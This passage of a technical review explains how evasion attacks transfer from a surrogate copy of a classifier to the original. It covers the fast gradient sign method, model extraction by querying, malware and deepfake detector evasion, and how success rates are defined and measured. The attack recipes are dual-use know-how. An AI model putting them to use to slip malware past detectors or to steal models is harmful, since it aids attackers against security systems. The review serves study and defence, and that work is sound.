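# How Evasion Attacks Transfer from a Copied Classifier to the Original, and What Shifting the Decision Boundary Does

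## How a copied classifier is used to fool the original

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or files into malicious and harmless. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from labelled examples. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. For example, a malware author might pad a malicious file with harmless content until a detector lets it through.

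Attackers often cannot look inside the classifier they want to fool, called the victim, and can only send it inputs and read the labels it returns. They can still train a copy on those labels, find inputs that fool the copy, and submit those inputs to the victim. The copy is usually called a surrogate, and sometimes a "substitute" or "proxy". The attack transfers when an input that fools the surrogate also fools the victim.

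### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier usually computes a numerical score and assigns the label based on it. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues write this score as g(x), where x is the list of features that the classifier measures. A file with a score below zero is classified as legitimate, and any other file as malicious. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes from one class to the other, here the points where g(x) = 0.

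Take an invented detector with only two features: x₁, how many network connections a program opens per minute, and x₂, how many windows it draws on the screen per minute. Suppose that training has produced the score

g(x) = 0.6·x₁ − 0.8·x₂ − 1.8

On a graph with the two features as axes, the boundary is a straight line, with "malicious" on one side and "legitimate" on the other. A malicious program with x₁ = 9 and x₂ = 2 scores 2.0, so the detector catches it. The distance from an unmodified input to the boundary is its margin. The squares of the two weights, 0.6 and −0.8, sum to 1, so the score equals the distance and the program's margin is 2.0. Changing the constant 1.8 slides the line sideways, while changing the weights turns it. A neural network's boundary is curved, and its margin has no such simple formula.

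Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a classifier labels correctly. It doesn't measure how far inputs lie from the decision boundary, so a classifier can have high clean accuracy even when nearly all of them lie close to it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an example using a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This is a linear classifier like the one above, but with hundreds of pixels as its features. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

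### Crafting an input that crosses the boundary

The recipe for that change is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

L is the loss, which training reduces and which is large when the classifier's answer is far from the correct label. Its gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient value, so every feature moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction makes the classifier's answer worse.

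Lowering the score of the malicious program at (9, 2) makes the detector's answer worse, so the attack decreases x₁ and increases x₂. Each unit of ε lowers the score by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. With ε = 2, the program moves to (7, 4) and scores −0.8, so the detector classifies it as legitimate.

The change to each feature has to be large when there are only two features but can be tiny when there are many, which is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why such attacks exist. If a linear classifier has n features and the average size of a weight is m, changing every feature by ε, each in the direction that pushes the score the same way, moves the score by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of features, while the change to each one stays at ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. For logistic regression, the method finds the most damaging change that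 the limit ε allows. For a neural network it is an approximation, because it treats the loss as linear around the input, but it often works well. At ε = 0.25, a neural network for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images.

The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. A single long step relies on the boundary being straight near the input, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the resulting inputs as "underfitting" the model when the changes are large. Iterated versions take many small steps of size α and recompute the gradient after each:

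xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where "clip" pulls the result back to within ε of the original input. This follows a curved boundary much better. It is also where the surrogate and the victim start to come apart, as a recent benchmark shows. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 photographs using one image classifier, ResNet-50, as the surrogate, and then showed them to others. The surrogate here was an ordinary network for the same task, with no training on the victims' answers. The numbers are the percentage of altered images that each network mislabelled.

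| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

A ten-step attack fools the surrogate almost every time, but it fools the other two networks less often than a one-step attack does. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already noticed a milder form of this effect and recommended single-step attacks against unseen models. Adding momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next step, makes the ten-step attack transfer slightly better than the one-step attack. Later methods transfer much better still, and one in the same benchmark fools VGG-16 84.6% of the time and ViT 46.3% of the time. Iteration therefore doesn't in itself reduce transfer, but an attack's success on the surrogate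 is a poor predictor of its success on the victim.

How far the input goes past the boundary also matters. In the two-feature example, ε = 1.5 would have been enough to cross it, with a score of −0.1. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can thwart an input that only just crosses by adjusting the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker lowers the score as far as the allowed changes permit. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between "minimum-distance" attacks, which stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, and "maximum-confidence" attacks, which use the whole budget of changes and tend to transfer better. An attack input's depth is its distance past the victim's average boundary, and it is negative if the input falls short. An input can lie far past the surrogate's boundary but have little or no depth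 on the victim.

### Attacking without seeing inside

All of this requires the gradient, which an attacker can't compute without the classifier's internals. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between. They might know which features the classifier uses but not what it learned about them.

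The attack through a surrogate turns a black-box problem into a white-box one, in two steps.

1. The attacker collects inputs of the right kind, sends them to the victim and records the labels. These pairs become the training set for the surrogate. What counts here is the victim's answer, right or wrong, because the aim is to reproduce the victim's boundary, mistakes included. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same label, measures how well this has worked.
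2. The attacker now owns a model with known internals, computes gradients on it, crafts inputs that fool it, and submits them to the victim.

Other black-box methods skip the copy and query the victim repeatedly while adjusting a single input. Papers also use the word "transfer" differently. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) assumes an attacker who sends the victim no queries while crafting the input, and Demontis and colleagues assume no query access, so the attacker has to train the surrogate on data from elsewhere. Being able to query the victim helps an attacker train the surrogate, but with or without queries, nothing guarantees that inputs crafted on the surrogate will fool the victim. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) finds this lack of a guarantee in known black-box attacks generally.

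### Where the attack came from

Researchers were evading linear spam filters by 2004. Biggio and colleagues extended the idea to non-linear classifiers and to attackers who have only a copy of the classifier. They tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files that used counts of about a hundred keywords as features. Objects are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without breaking it, so they allowed the attack only to raise the counts. An attacker with full knowledge evaded a linear detector almost every time by adding five to ten keywords. When the attacker instead had to train a surrogate on just 100 files labelled by the original classifier, the evasion rate was only slightly lower. This attacker still knew the features and the type of classifier, so the attack would be grey-box in NIST's terms. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF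 detectors, these results were the first to show that non-linear malware detectors can be evaded in this way.

Neural networks at first looked harder to evade in those experiments because their score is nearly flat far from the boundary. The gradient there gives the attack no direction to follow, so it stalls. Biggio and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the attack's objective that pulls the input towards regions where legitimate files are common.

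*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images with barely visible changes that make a network fail. Some of these images also fooled networks with different layers or networks trained on entirely separate data, although Szegedy and colleagues had expected each network to have its own weak spots. The rates were modest by later standards. Between two similar networks for handwritten digits, 6.6% of the examples carried over in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Neither network made errors on the unmodified images, so the changes caused all of these failures. Random noise of a larger size fooled neither network. The attack searched for the smallest change that works, so its examples barely crossed the decision boundary of the network they were made for. Examples made for a heavily constrained linear classifier,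 which needed more than twice the distortion, fooled the same two networks nearly half the time.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016, published at a conference in 2017), Papernot, Jha and colleagues turned this into an attack on services whose inner workings they could not see. They had three companies' online platforms train digit classifiers automatically, then used only the labels that the finished classifiers returned. (NIST's taxonomy describes these as score queries, but the team discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned.) The attack on MetaMind, a deep-learning service, began with 150 images. In each round, the team trained a surrogate, moved every image a small step in the direction to which the surrogate was most sensitive, and had MetaMind's classifier label the results. This concentrates the queries where the surrogate's output is changing.

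With the gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the crafted images. Amazon's mislabelled 96.19% and Google's 88.94%, each after only 800 queries. On ordinary images, the three classifiers were 94.97%, 92.17% and 92% accurate, respectively. The surrogates were mediocre. The one behind the MetaMind result classified only 81.20% of ordinary digits correctly. A second one, which started from 100 digits the team had drawn on a laptop trackpad, classified 67.00% correctly, and 78.72% of the images crafted with it still fooled MetaMind's classifier. On a harder task, traffic signs, the surrogates misclassified nearly all of the crafted images and the victim misclassified 64% to 69%.

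These figures come from an easy setting for the attacker. The digits are small grey images, and ε = 0.3 changes each pixel by almost a third of the brightness scale. People can still read the digits but would certainly notice the change. Amazon's model was also a form of logistic regression, which has little capacity to resist such changes. The experiments do show, however, that an attacker needs neither the victim's training data nor its architecture.

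In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested more types of victim. They crafted images of digits to fool one type of model and tried them on others. A support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary so as to maximise the margin) mislabelled 91.43% of the inputs crafted on a logistic regression, and a decision tree mislabelled 87.42%. A neural network mislabelled far fewer, between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the type of surrogate.

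### A boundary that moves

In all of these experiments, the victim did not change between the copying and the attack. A fixed shift moves the victim's decision boundary once and leaves it there, as when the operator retrains the classifier or resets its threshold. A random shift moves the boundary randomly at each query, as when noise disturbs the classifier's arithmetic, so the same file can be classified as malicious one time and harmless the next.

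Randomly shifting the decision boundary makes the labels that the attacker collects inconsistent, which should spoil the copy, and the boundary will have moved again by the time the crafted input arrives. *Stochastic-HMDs* (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, 2021) used this reasoning to build a defence for malware detectors. It proposed running the detector's arithmetic at a supply voltage too low for reliable results, and simulated the resulting errors. The copies got worse, but a larger share of the evasive malware got past the detector as the fault rate, the rate at which errors enter the arithmetic, increased. The paper nevertheless lists reduced transfer among the benefits of the noise.

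They attribute the rise to the faults' effect on the boundary, saying that moving it helps as long as classification stays reliable, but that too many faults make the detector too inaccurate to recognise evasive malware. That is plausible at high fault rates, but it leaves open how much of the rise comes from the attack, since a detector that noisy would also miss some unmodified malware.

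## What counts as a transferred attack

Papers differ on whether to count a modified file as a success if the victim would also have missed the unmodified version, and on which inputs to include in the rate's denominator. Most call the result an "attack success rate", so two figures with the same name can measure different things.

### Three rates from one experiment

Suppose an attacker modifies 1,000 malicious files to fool a surrogate. The surrogate labels 900 of them legitimate. The attacker submits those 900 to the victim, which labels 300 legitimate. The victim also misses the original versions of 60 of those 300, but it catches the originals of the other 840 submitted files.

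| Successes | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 files that evade the victim | all 1,000 files | 30% |
| 300 files that evade the victim | 900 files that fooled the surrogate | 33.3% |
| 240 files that evade the victim only when modified | 840 submitted files that the victim catches unmodified | 28.6% |

The 30% is the success rate of the whole attack, counting the files on which it failed before reaching the victim. The 33.3% is the transfer rate in the strict sense, which is the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. The 28.6% excludes the files that needed no attack.

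The gap between the first two rates depends on how often the attack fools the surrogate. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for attacks on deepfake detectors, which are built to tell manipulated images from real ones. One attack fooled at least one of two surrogates on 91.4% of the images. It fooled the victim on 15.1% of all images and on 16.5% of those that had fooled a surrogate. Most of the other attacks fooled a surrogate every time, so their two rates are equal. The rates would be far apart, at 30% and 75%, if only 400 of the 1,000 files had fooled the surrogate and 300 of those had evaded the victim.

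Studies commonly leave out inputs that the victim already gets wrong. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, do so to separate the errors an attack causes from those a detector makes anyway. With malware, those existing errors can be very common. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, attacked seven types of Android malware detector with malware from 2022, the year after the detectors' training data. The detectors misclassified 63.8% of this malware before any modification, so if all files were counted, an attacker who changed nothing would have had a success rate of about 64%. McFadden and colleagues therefore tested only on malware that every detector caught. This makes the detectors comparable, but it also tends to remove the files with the smallest margins, which are the easiest to push across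 the boundary.

Some papers also divide one success rate by another, and these too use different denominators. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the victim, to allow for victims that are hard to fool by any attack. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, divide it by the success rate on the surrogate. If an attack transfers 20% of the time, always fools the surrogate, and would fool the victim 40% of the time with white-box access, it scores 0.5 by the first method and 0.2 by the second.

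### Targeted and untargeted transfer

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack only if it gives the label that the attacker chose. If F is the victim, x′ the modified input, y the correct label and t the chosen one, the conditions are

untargeted: F(x′) ≠ y

targeted: F(x′) = t

For a malicious file and a detector with two classes, the targeted and untargeted conditions are the same, because the only wrong label is "legitimate". They differ if the test set also contains legitimate files. An untargeted count then includes legitimate files that the victim now labels as malicious, which are errors but not evasions.

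Targeted transfer is much harder with many classes and rarely happens by chance. If a victim with K classes errs by chance, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the error matches the attacker's label with probability 1/(K − 1). For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, that is about one error in a thousand. A two-class detector has only one wrong label for a malicious file, so every chance error on such a file looks like a successful attack.

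### When the victim's answers vary

Checking the unmodified file first works if the victim always gives the same answer to the same file. It fails if the answers vary.

If a noisy detector has a 10% chance of missing any malicious file at each submission, an attack that has no effect can appear to succeed 10% of the time. A tester submits 1,000 original files once, keeps the 900 or so that the detector catches, and submits their modified versions. The detector misses about 90 of these by chance, so the tester reports a 10% success rate over inputs that the detector had classified correctly. If the detector had missed the same 100 files every time, keeping only the caught files would have removed them all, and the rate would have been zero. A real noisy detector is somewhere in between, because files near its boundary change label often and files far from it rarely do.

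Some definitions make this worse. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts a success whenever the victim's label for the modified input differs from its label for the original. For a victim with fixed answers, this reasonably allows for differences in clean accuracy. For the imaginary detector, it gives a success rate of 18%, because the detector catches the original and misses the modified file in 9% of cases, and misses the original and catches the modified file in another 9%.

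The remedy is to compare probabilities instead of single answers. Let p(x) be the chance that the victim labels file x as legitimate at one submission. The net transfer rate is

average of p(x′) − p(x) over the submitted files

or the chance of evasion with the change minus the chance without it. For the useless attack, this is 10% − 10% = 0. In the example with 1,000 files, where the victim's answers are fixed, it is 300/900 − 60/900 = 26.7%. Dividing that by the share of submitted files that the victim catches unmodified, 840/900, gives the 28.6% in the table.

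The subtraction has to use the ordinary miss rate of the same files. Files that easily evade the surrogate may also lie close to the victim's boundary, in which case the victim misses them more often than it misses malware in general. Subtracting the general miss rate would then attribute some of those misses to the attack.

The tester estimates the two probabilities by submitting each original and each modified file k times, then takes the difference between the shares that get through. With n files and fresh, independent noise at every submission, the standard error due to the noise is at most √(1/(2nk)). For 900 files, that is 2.4 percentage points with one submission of each version and 0.7 with ten. One submission of each is therefore often enough to estimate the average. Repeated submissions are more useful for finding out whether files differ in their chance of evasion. An average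 chance of 30% could mean that 30% of the files always get through, or that every file gets through three times in ten.

That difference matters when an attacker can try again. McFadden and colleagues count a file as evasive if the detector misses it in any of up to twenty submissions, and the attacker can modify the file further between submissions. Under the same rule, the imaginary detector would miss 88% of unmodified malware, since the chance of catching a file twenty times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A fair comparison therefore requires giving unmodified files as many attempts as modified ones.

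The net rate can also mislead, because it can't exceed the share of unmodified malware that the victim detects. If a detector misses half of all unmodified malware, its net transfer rate is at most 50%, so its poor detection makes it look robust to transferred attacks. Readers need the miss rate on unmodified malware to interpret the net rate.

A positive net rate also doesn't prove that the surrogate helped. As a control, McFadden and colleagues added pieces of harmless code to the malware at random. The modified files evaded the detectors 59.4% of the time, averaged over 1,764 combinations of surrogate and victim. The best earlier attack, which chose its additions by their effect on the surrogate's score, succeeded 65.2% of the time, and their own method 78.8%. Ordinary misses don't explain the 59.4%, because every detector had caught these files unmodified. Most of the earlier attack's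 success seems to come from adding harmless code and having twenty attempts, and only about six percentage points from the surrogate's guidance.

### How the test set-up changes the result

Many early experiments used a surrogate and a victim with the same training data, the same class proportions and often the same architecture. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested what happens when these differ. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance (the class proportions in the training data). Each of the three either matches or doesn't, which gives eight cases, from C1 (all match) to C8 (none match).

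They built three two-class tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women) and collected images for each from both Bing and Google. For each task and image source, they trained three architectures at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, making 72 models in total. They crafted 300 images per surrogate with each of seven attacks and tried them on all 24 models for the same task. They also tested six simple alterations, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square, for a total of 12,960 tests.

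Architecture had the clearest effect. Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, and almost failed when they didn't. When the victim was trained on a 20/80 class mix, images of the rarer class were easy to disguise as the common one, and the reverse was very hard. Malware is usually the rarer class, so this favours the attacker. The source of the images had a less consistent effect. In classifying men and women, attacks crafted on models trained on Bing images and tried on models trained on Google images worked better than the reverse, but for cats and dogs the direction made little difference.

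Some of these effects may come from the victims' ordinary errors. Alecci and colleagues used only images that "the model" had classified correctly, without specifying which model. They probably meant the surrogate, because they made each set of images once per surrogate and then showed it to 24 victims. If so, images that a victim would have misclassified without an attack count as successes. That would inflate the success rates on the men-and-women task, where the victims were least accurate and the attacks seemed to transfer best. It would also inflate them for the rarer class, which models are more likely to get wrong because they trained on fewer examples of it. The attacks could also change the images a lot, since the altered images only had to average 0.4 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

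*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to victims with adversarial training, whose training data included attacked inputs with the correct labels. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied four of the eight cases to deepfake detectors. A strong iterated attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when everything matched and 89.8% when only the architecture differed. With a different dataset, it succeeded 65.1% of the time on the same architecture and 66.7% on another.

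"Different dataset" means something different in these two studies. Alecci and colleagues trained the surrogate and the victim on different data, while Serrano and colleagues trained all their detectors on one collection and took only the test images from another. Serrano and colleagues also counted every misclassified image, and their detectors were much worse on the new collection even without an attack. The AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine image, fell from 95.4% on the familiar collection to 79.8% on the new one. Part of the remaining 65% is therefore probably ordinary error, and the attack itself may have weakened more than it appears to have.

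#### Permissive and strict protocols

Papers on image classifiers often count any wrong label and allow changes of up to ε = 16/255, about 6% of the brightness scale. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that such changes can damage an image enough to confuse many models, even if the models have no weakness in common. They tested seven attacks on 500 images that every model classified correctly, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. These are the results for the attack that transferred best, in percent:

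| Success means | ε | Surrogate | Average of three victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 16/255 | 99.8 | 71.9 |
| Any wrong label | 4/255 | 96.4 | 14.3 |
| The chosen label | 16/255 | 100.0 | 11.7 |
| The chosen label | 4/255 | 95.0 | 0.3 |

The same attack transfers 71.9% of the time or almost never, depending on how transfer is defined, while its success on the surrogate barely changes. The strict definitions give better evidence that two models share a weakness, but they don't necessarily measure risk better, because an attacker who only needs a wrong label doesn't care why the victim gives it. Damage to the image can't fully explain the 71.9% rate, since a plain iterated attack with the same limit of 16/255 fooled the victims only 6.2% of the time.

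The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the protocol. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues crafted the plain iterated attack on an adversarially trained network instead, its average success rose from 6.2% to 78.5%. *Defense That Attacks* also finds, across 36 models, that adversarially trained surrogates produce attacks that transfer better. An average over many surrogates can therefore hide how vulnerable a victim is to a well-chosen one, as Mamede and colleagues also warn.

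Adversarially training the victim has the opposite effect. Djilani and colleagues found that the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a victim trained with a 2020 form of adversarial training. A shared architecture doesn't make up for the difference in training. At ε = 4/255, none of the seven attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one more than 2.2% of the time. Alecci and colleagues trained all their models in the ordinary way, which may be why architecture stood out so clearly in their results.

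#### Malware detectors

Alevcan and colleagues attacked a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained to detect malicious Windows programs from 30 features. They trained a small neural network on the forest's labels as the surrogate. They define the success rate as the share of all test files that the forest mislabels. About half of these files are legitimate. The forest mislabels 11.8% of the files even when they are unmodified, so the last column below subtracts that figure. All rates are in percent, and ε is in standard deviations of each feature.

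| ε | One step | Ten steps | One step, minus ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.05 | 32.1 | 27.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.10 | 45.4 | 36.2 | 33.6 |
| 0.15 | 52.9 | 43.7 | 41.1 |
| 0.20 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 40.9 |

At the smallest change, ordinary errors account for more than half of the reported success. The net transfer rate for malicious files alone is the drop in the detector's recall, the share of malicious files it catches. With the one-step attack at ε = 0.15, recall fell from 89.3% to 47.5%, so the net transfer rate was 41.8%.

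The one-step attack beats the ten-step attack at every size, as it did on some image classifiers, but the evidence comes from one pair of models. The attacks also changed the feature values directly, without building programs that have those values, so Alevcan and colleagues call their rates an upper bound. Their ratio of victim success to surrogate success adds little, because the published values imply that both attacks fooled the surrogate about 66% of the time at every size, although they describe its error rate as rising with ε.

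Even the definition of malware affects the rate. McFadden and colleagues labelled an app as malicious if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. When they raised the threshold to four, their attack's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They attribute the rise to surrogates that imitated the victims better and to a larger set of malware that all the detectors caught.

### What a reader needs to know

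*SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, classifies them by what the attacker has to work with: whether queries are allowed, what the victim returns, and how good and how plentiful the attacker's own data is. A transfer rate is hard to interpret without these details. It also needs the following:

- **The counts.** How many inputs the attacker started with, how many fooled the surrogate, how many fooled the victim, and how many of those the victim also gets wrong unmodified. Any of the rates above can then be calculated.
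- **The meaning of success.** Any wrong label or a chosen one, and for a detector, whether the count covers only malicious inputs.
- **The number of submissions.** For a noisy victim, this means the number for both the modified and the original files, with the ordinary miss rate given separately.
- **The size of the change.** This includes the unit, whether a modified program still works, and how well random changes of the same size do.
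- **The two models.** Their architectures, the overlap and class balance of their training data, and any adversarial training. If there were several surrogates, the report should give the best result as well as the average.

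## How faithful the copy is, and what noisy answers do to it

An attacker who trains a surrogate on the victim's labels has to choose which inputs to send. Sending every possible input is impossible, since a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Papernot and colleagues tried sending random noise, but their surrogates learned nothing useful from the labels, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. Their method therefore starts from a few real inputs and builds the rest from those.

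### Training the surrogate

1. Collect a small set of seed inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the inputs. For images, this would usually be a convolutional network.
3. Send the inputs to the victim and record the labels.
4. Train the surrogate on these pairs.
5. Make a new input from each existing one by moving it a small step towards the surrogate's decision boundary, and add the new inputs to the set.
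6. Go back to step 3, and repeat until the queries run out.

In later versions of the method, step 5 uses the formula

x′ = x + λ·sign(∇L(F(x), O(x)))

where F is the surrogate, O(x) is the victim's label and λ is the step size. This is the fast gradient sign method again, but here the attacker wants a label for x′ and doesn't care whether x′ fools anything. If the surrogate gives x and x′ different labels, the victim's label for x′ either confirms the surrogate's boundary or corrects it. In the original version by Papernot and colleagues, the step follows the gradient of the surrogate's score for the victim's label, which points the opposite way. They got a better copy by reversing the direction every few rounds.

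The set doubles in each round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 inputs after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To use fewer queries, the attacker can stop doubling after some round and extend only a random sample from then on. With 100 seeds, three rounds of doubling followed by seven rounds of 400 new inputs take 3,600 queries in total. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, say this kind of refinement, where earlier answers guide later queries, reduces the total number needed.

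Using unlabelled data also reduces the number of queries needed. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) copied a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A surrogate trained on 250 labels from the victim agreed with the victim on 53.6% of the test images, which rose to 88.8% when the surrogate also learned from unlabelled photographs.

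### Fidelity and accuracy

An attacker can aim for an accurate surrogate or a faithful one. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two goals conflict whenever the victim makes mistakes, because a faithful copy repeats them.

In one experiment in *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained a surrogate that was more accurate than its victim but copied it imperfectly. The victim was a small network with 91.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The surrogate was a larger network, pretrained on another image collection and then trained on 45,000 of the victim's labels. Its accuracy was 96.29%, but its fidelity was only 91.95%. These figures imply that it reproduced 98% of the victim's correct answers and 19% of its mistakes.

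The same pattern appeared when the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture. Across three victims, the copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the victims' correct answers and 21% to 51% of their mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits the copy's fidelity. This is a strong tendency rather than a strict limit, because the 91.95% fidelity in the example is slightly higher than the victim's accuracy.

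A copy of a language model can also score well on tests without being the most faithful to the original. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six ways of copying a language model with 1,000 queries, and one produced a copy with nearly the best test scores but the lowest fidelity.

### Natural and random inputs

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered to fool the victim, and 60.2% on uniformly random pixels. They then gave the copies the same starting weights as the victim and the same order of training data, so that only tiny irregularities in the graphics hardware could make them differ. Fidelity rose only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%. So even an attacker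 who repeats the victim's training almost exactly gets a network that classifies many unusual inputs differently from the victim.

High fidelity on random inputs isn't enough either. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tested an older attack that starts from random inputs and searches for the boundary between them. Of the attacks they compared on handwritten digits, it produced the copies that agreed most with the victim on random inputs. But these copies agreed with the victim on only about 6% of real digits, and almost no targeted attacks transferred from them. For decision trees on tables of personal data, the choice of inputs for measuring fidelity seems to matter less. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) measures fidelity on both a test set and 3,000 uniformly random examples and finds the same trends.

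An attacker usually can't measure fidelity on the victim's real inputs, only on whatever data they have. Oliynyk and colleagues trained some surrogates on 45,000 pictures from an image generator. Fidelity was 91% to 98%, depending on the victim, on held-out pictures from the same generator, but only 74% to 79% on real photographs. An attacker who had only generated pictures to test on would think the copy was much more faithful than it is.

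### Does a more faithful copy transfer better?

Jagielski and colleagues argue that higher fidelity makes more attack inputs transfer. This is certainly true if the surrogate and the victim agree on every possible input, because anything that fools one then fools the other. They came close to this agreement for networks with a single hidden layer by solving for the weights directly, but their method needs the victim's raw scores at high numerical precision. They also prove that some networks would take an impractical number of queries to copy exactly.

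If an imperfect surrogate labels a set of modified malicious files legitimate, the transfer rate is the surrogate's fidelity on those files, meaning how often the original gives them the same label. The question is whether fidelity on ordinary inputs predicts the transfer rate.

A more faithful copy sometimes doesn't produce attacks that transfer better. Juuti and colleagues copied a traffic sign classifier in three ways, each with 110,880 queries, and varied only the training procedure and the way the attacker builds new queries. Agreement here is an average over the classes, so rare signs count as much as common ones. Both columns are in percent.

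| How the attacker builds new queries | Agreement on test images | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, original method | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| Several steps towards a random class | 47.6 | 84.8 |
| Random colour changes | 62.5 | 27.5 |

The most faithful copy was the worst one to attack from. Juuti and colleagues suggest that random colour changes helped because real photographs of signs vary a lot in contrast. That makes the copy better on real photographs, but the queries never cover the changes that turn one sign into another, which a targeted attack has to find. On handwritten digits, the first two methods gave the expected order, with agreement rising from 95.1% to 97.9% and targeted transfer from 10.6% to 39.3%.

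Training on the victim's probabilities instead of its labels also affected transfer and agreement unequally. With 50 real images per class and no artificial queries, it raised targeted transfer on traffic signs from 25% to 35%, but raised agreement by at most three percentage points.

Papernot and colleagues' results for digits suggest that more accurate surrogates transfer better. They trained nine surrogates with different architectures on the same kind of queries, and the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is about 0.88. The most accurate surrogate, at 82.8%, had a transfer rate of 75.7%, and the least accurate, at 69.0%, had a transfer rate of 47.0%. Nine networks are a small sample, and the figures are for accuracy rather than fidelity, although the two should be close for a victim that makes few mistakes. Papernot and colleagues themselves state that accuracy and transfer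 rate have "no strong correlation", but they base this on three surrogates for traffic signs, the least accurate of which transferred about as well as the others or better.

Attacks thus seem to transfer better from better copies when the copies come from the same procedure and differ only in how much they have learned. When the procedure changes, the relationship can disappear or reverse. Tripling the step size in step 5 changed the accuracy of a digit surrogate by no more than 3%, but cut the transfer rate at one attack size from 22.4% to 10.8%. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that attacks transfer much better from surrogates whose training stopped early than from fully trained ones.

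Other measures may predict transfer better than accuracy does. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), the best predictors were how closely the surrogate's gradients match the victim's and how smooth the surrogate is. Similarity between the networks' internal activations is less reliable. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) predicted transfer rates from it with over 90% accuracy for some attacks, but their results varied a lot between subsets of the data.

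### Equally faithful copies that disagree

Many different copies can fit the victim's labels on a limited set of inputs about equally well. Two copies that each agree with the victim on 96% of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 8%.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied this by copying a victim once and then generating thousands of slightly different versions of the copy. They did so by switching off a small random part of the network, between 1% and 10%, with 5,000 versions for each setting on most tasks. They used two main measures of disagreement:

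- Discrepancy is the share of inputs on which the most deviant version disagrees with the reference copy.
- Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one version disagrees with the reference copy.

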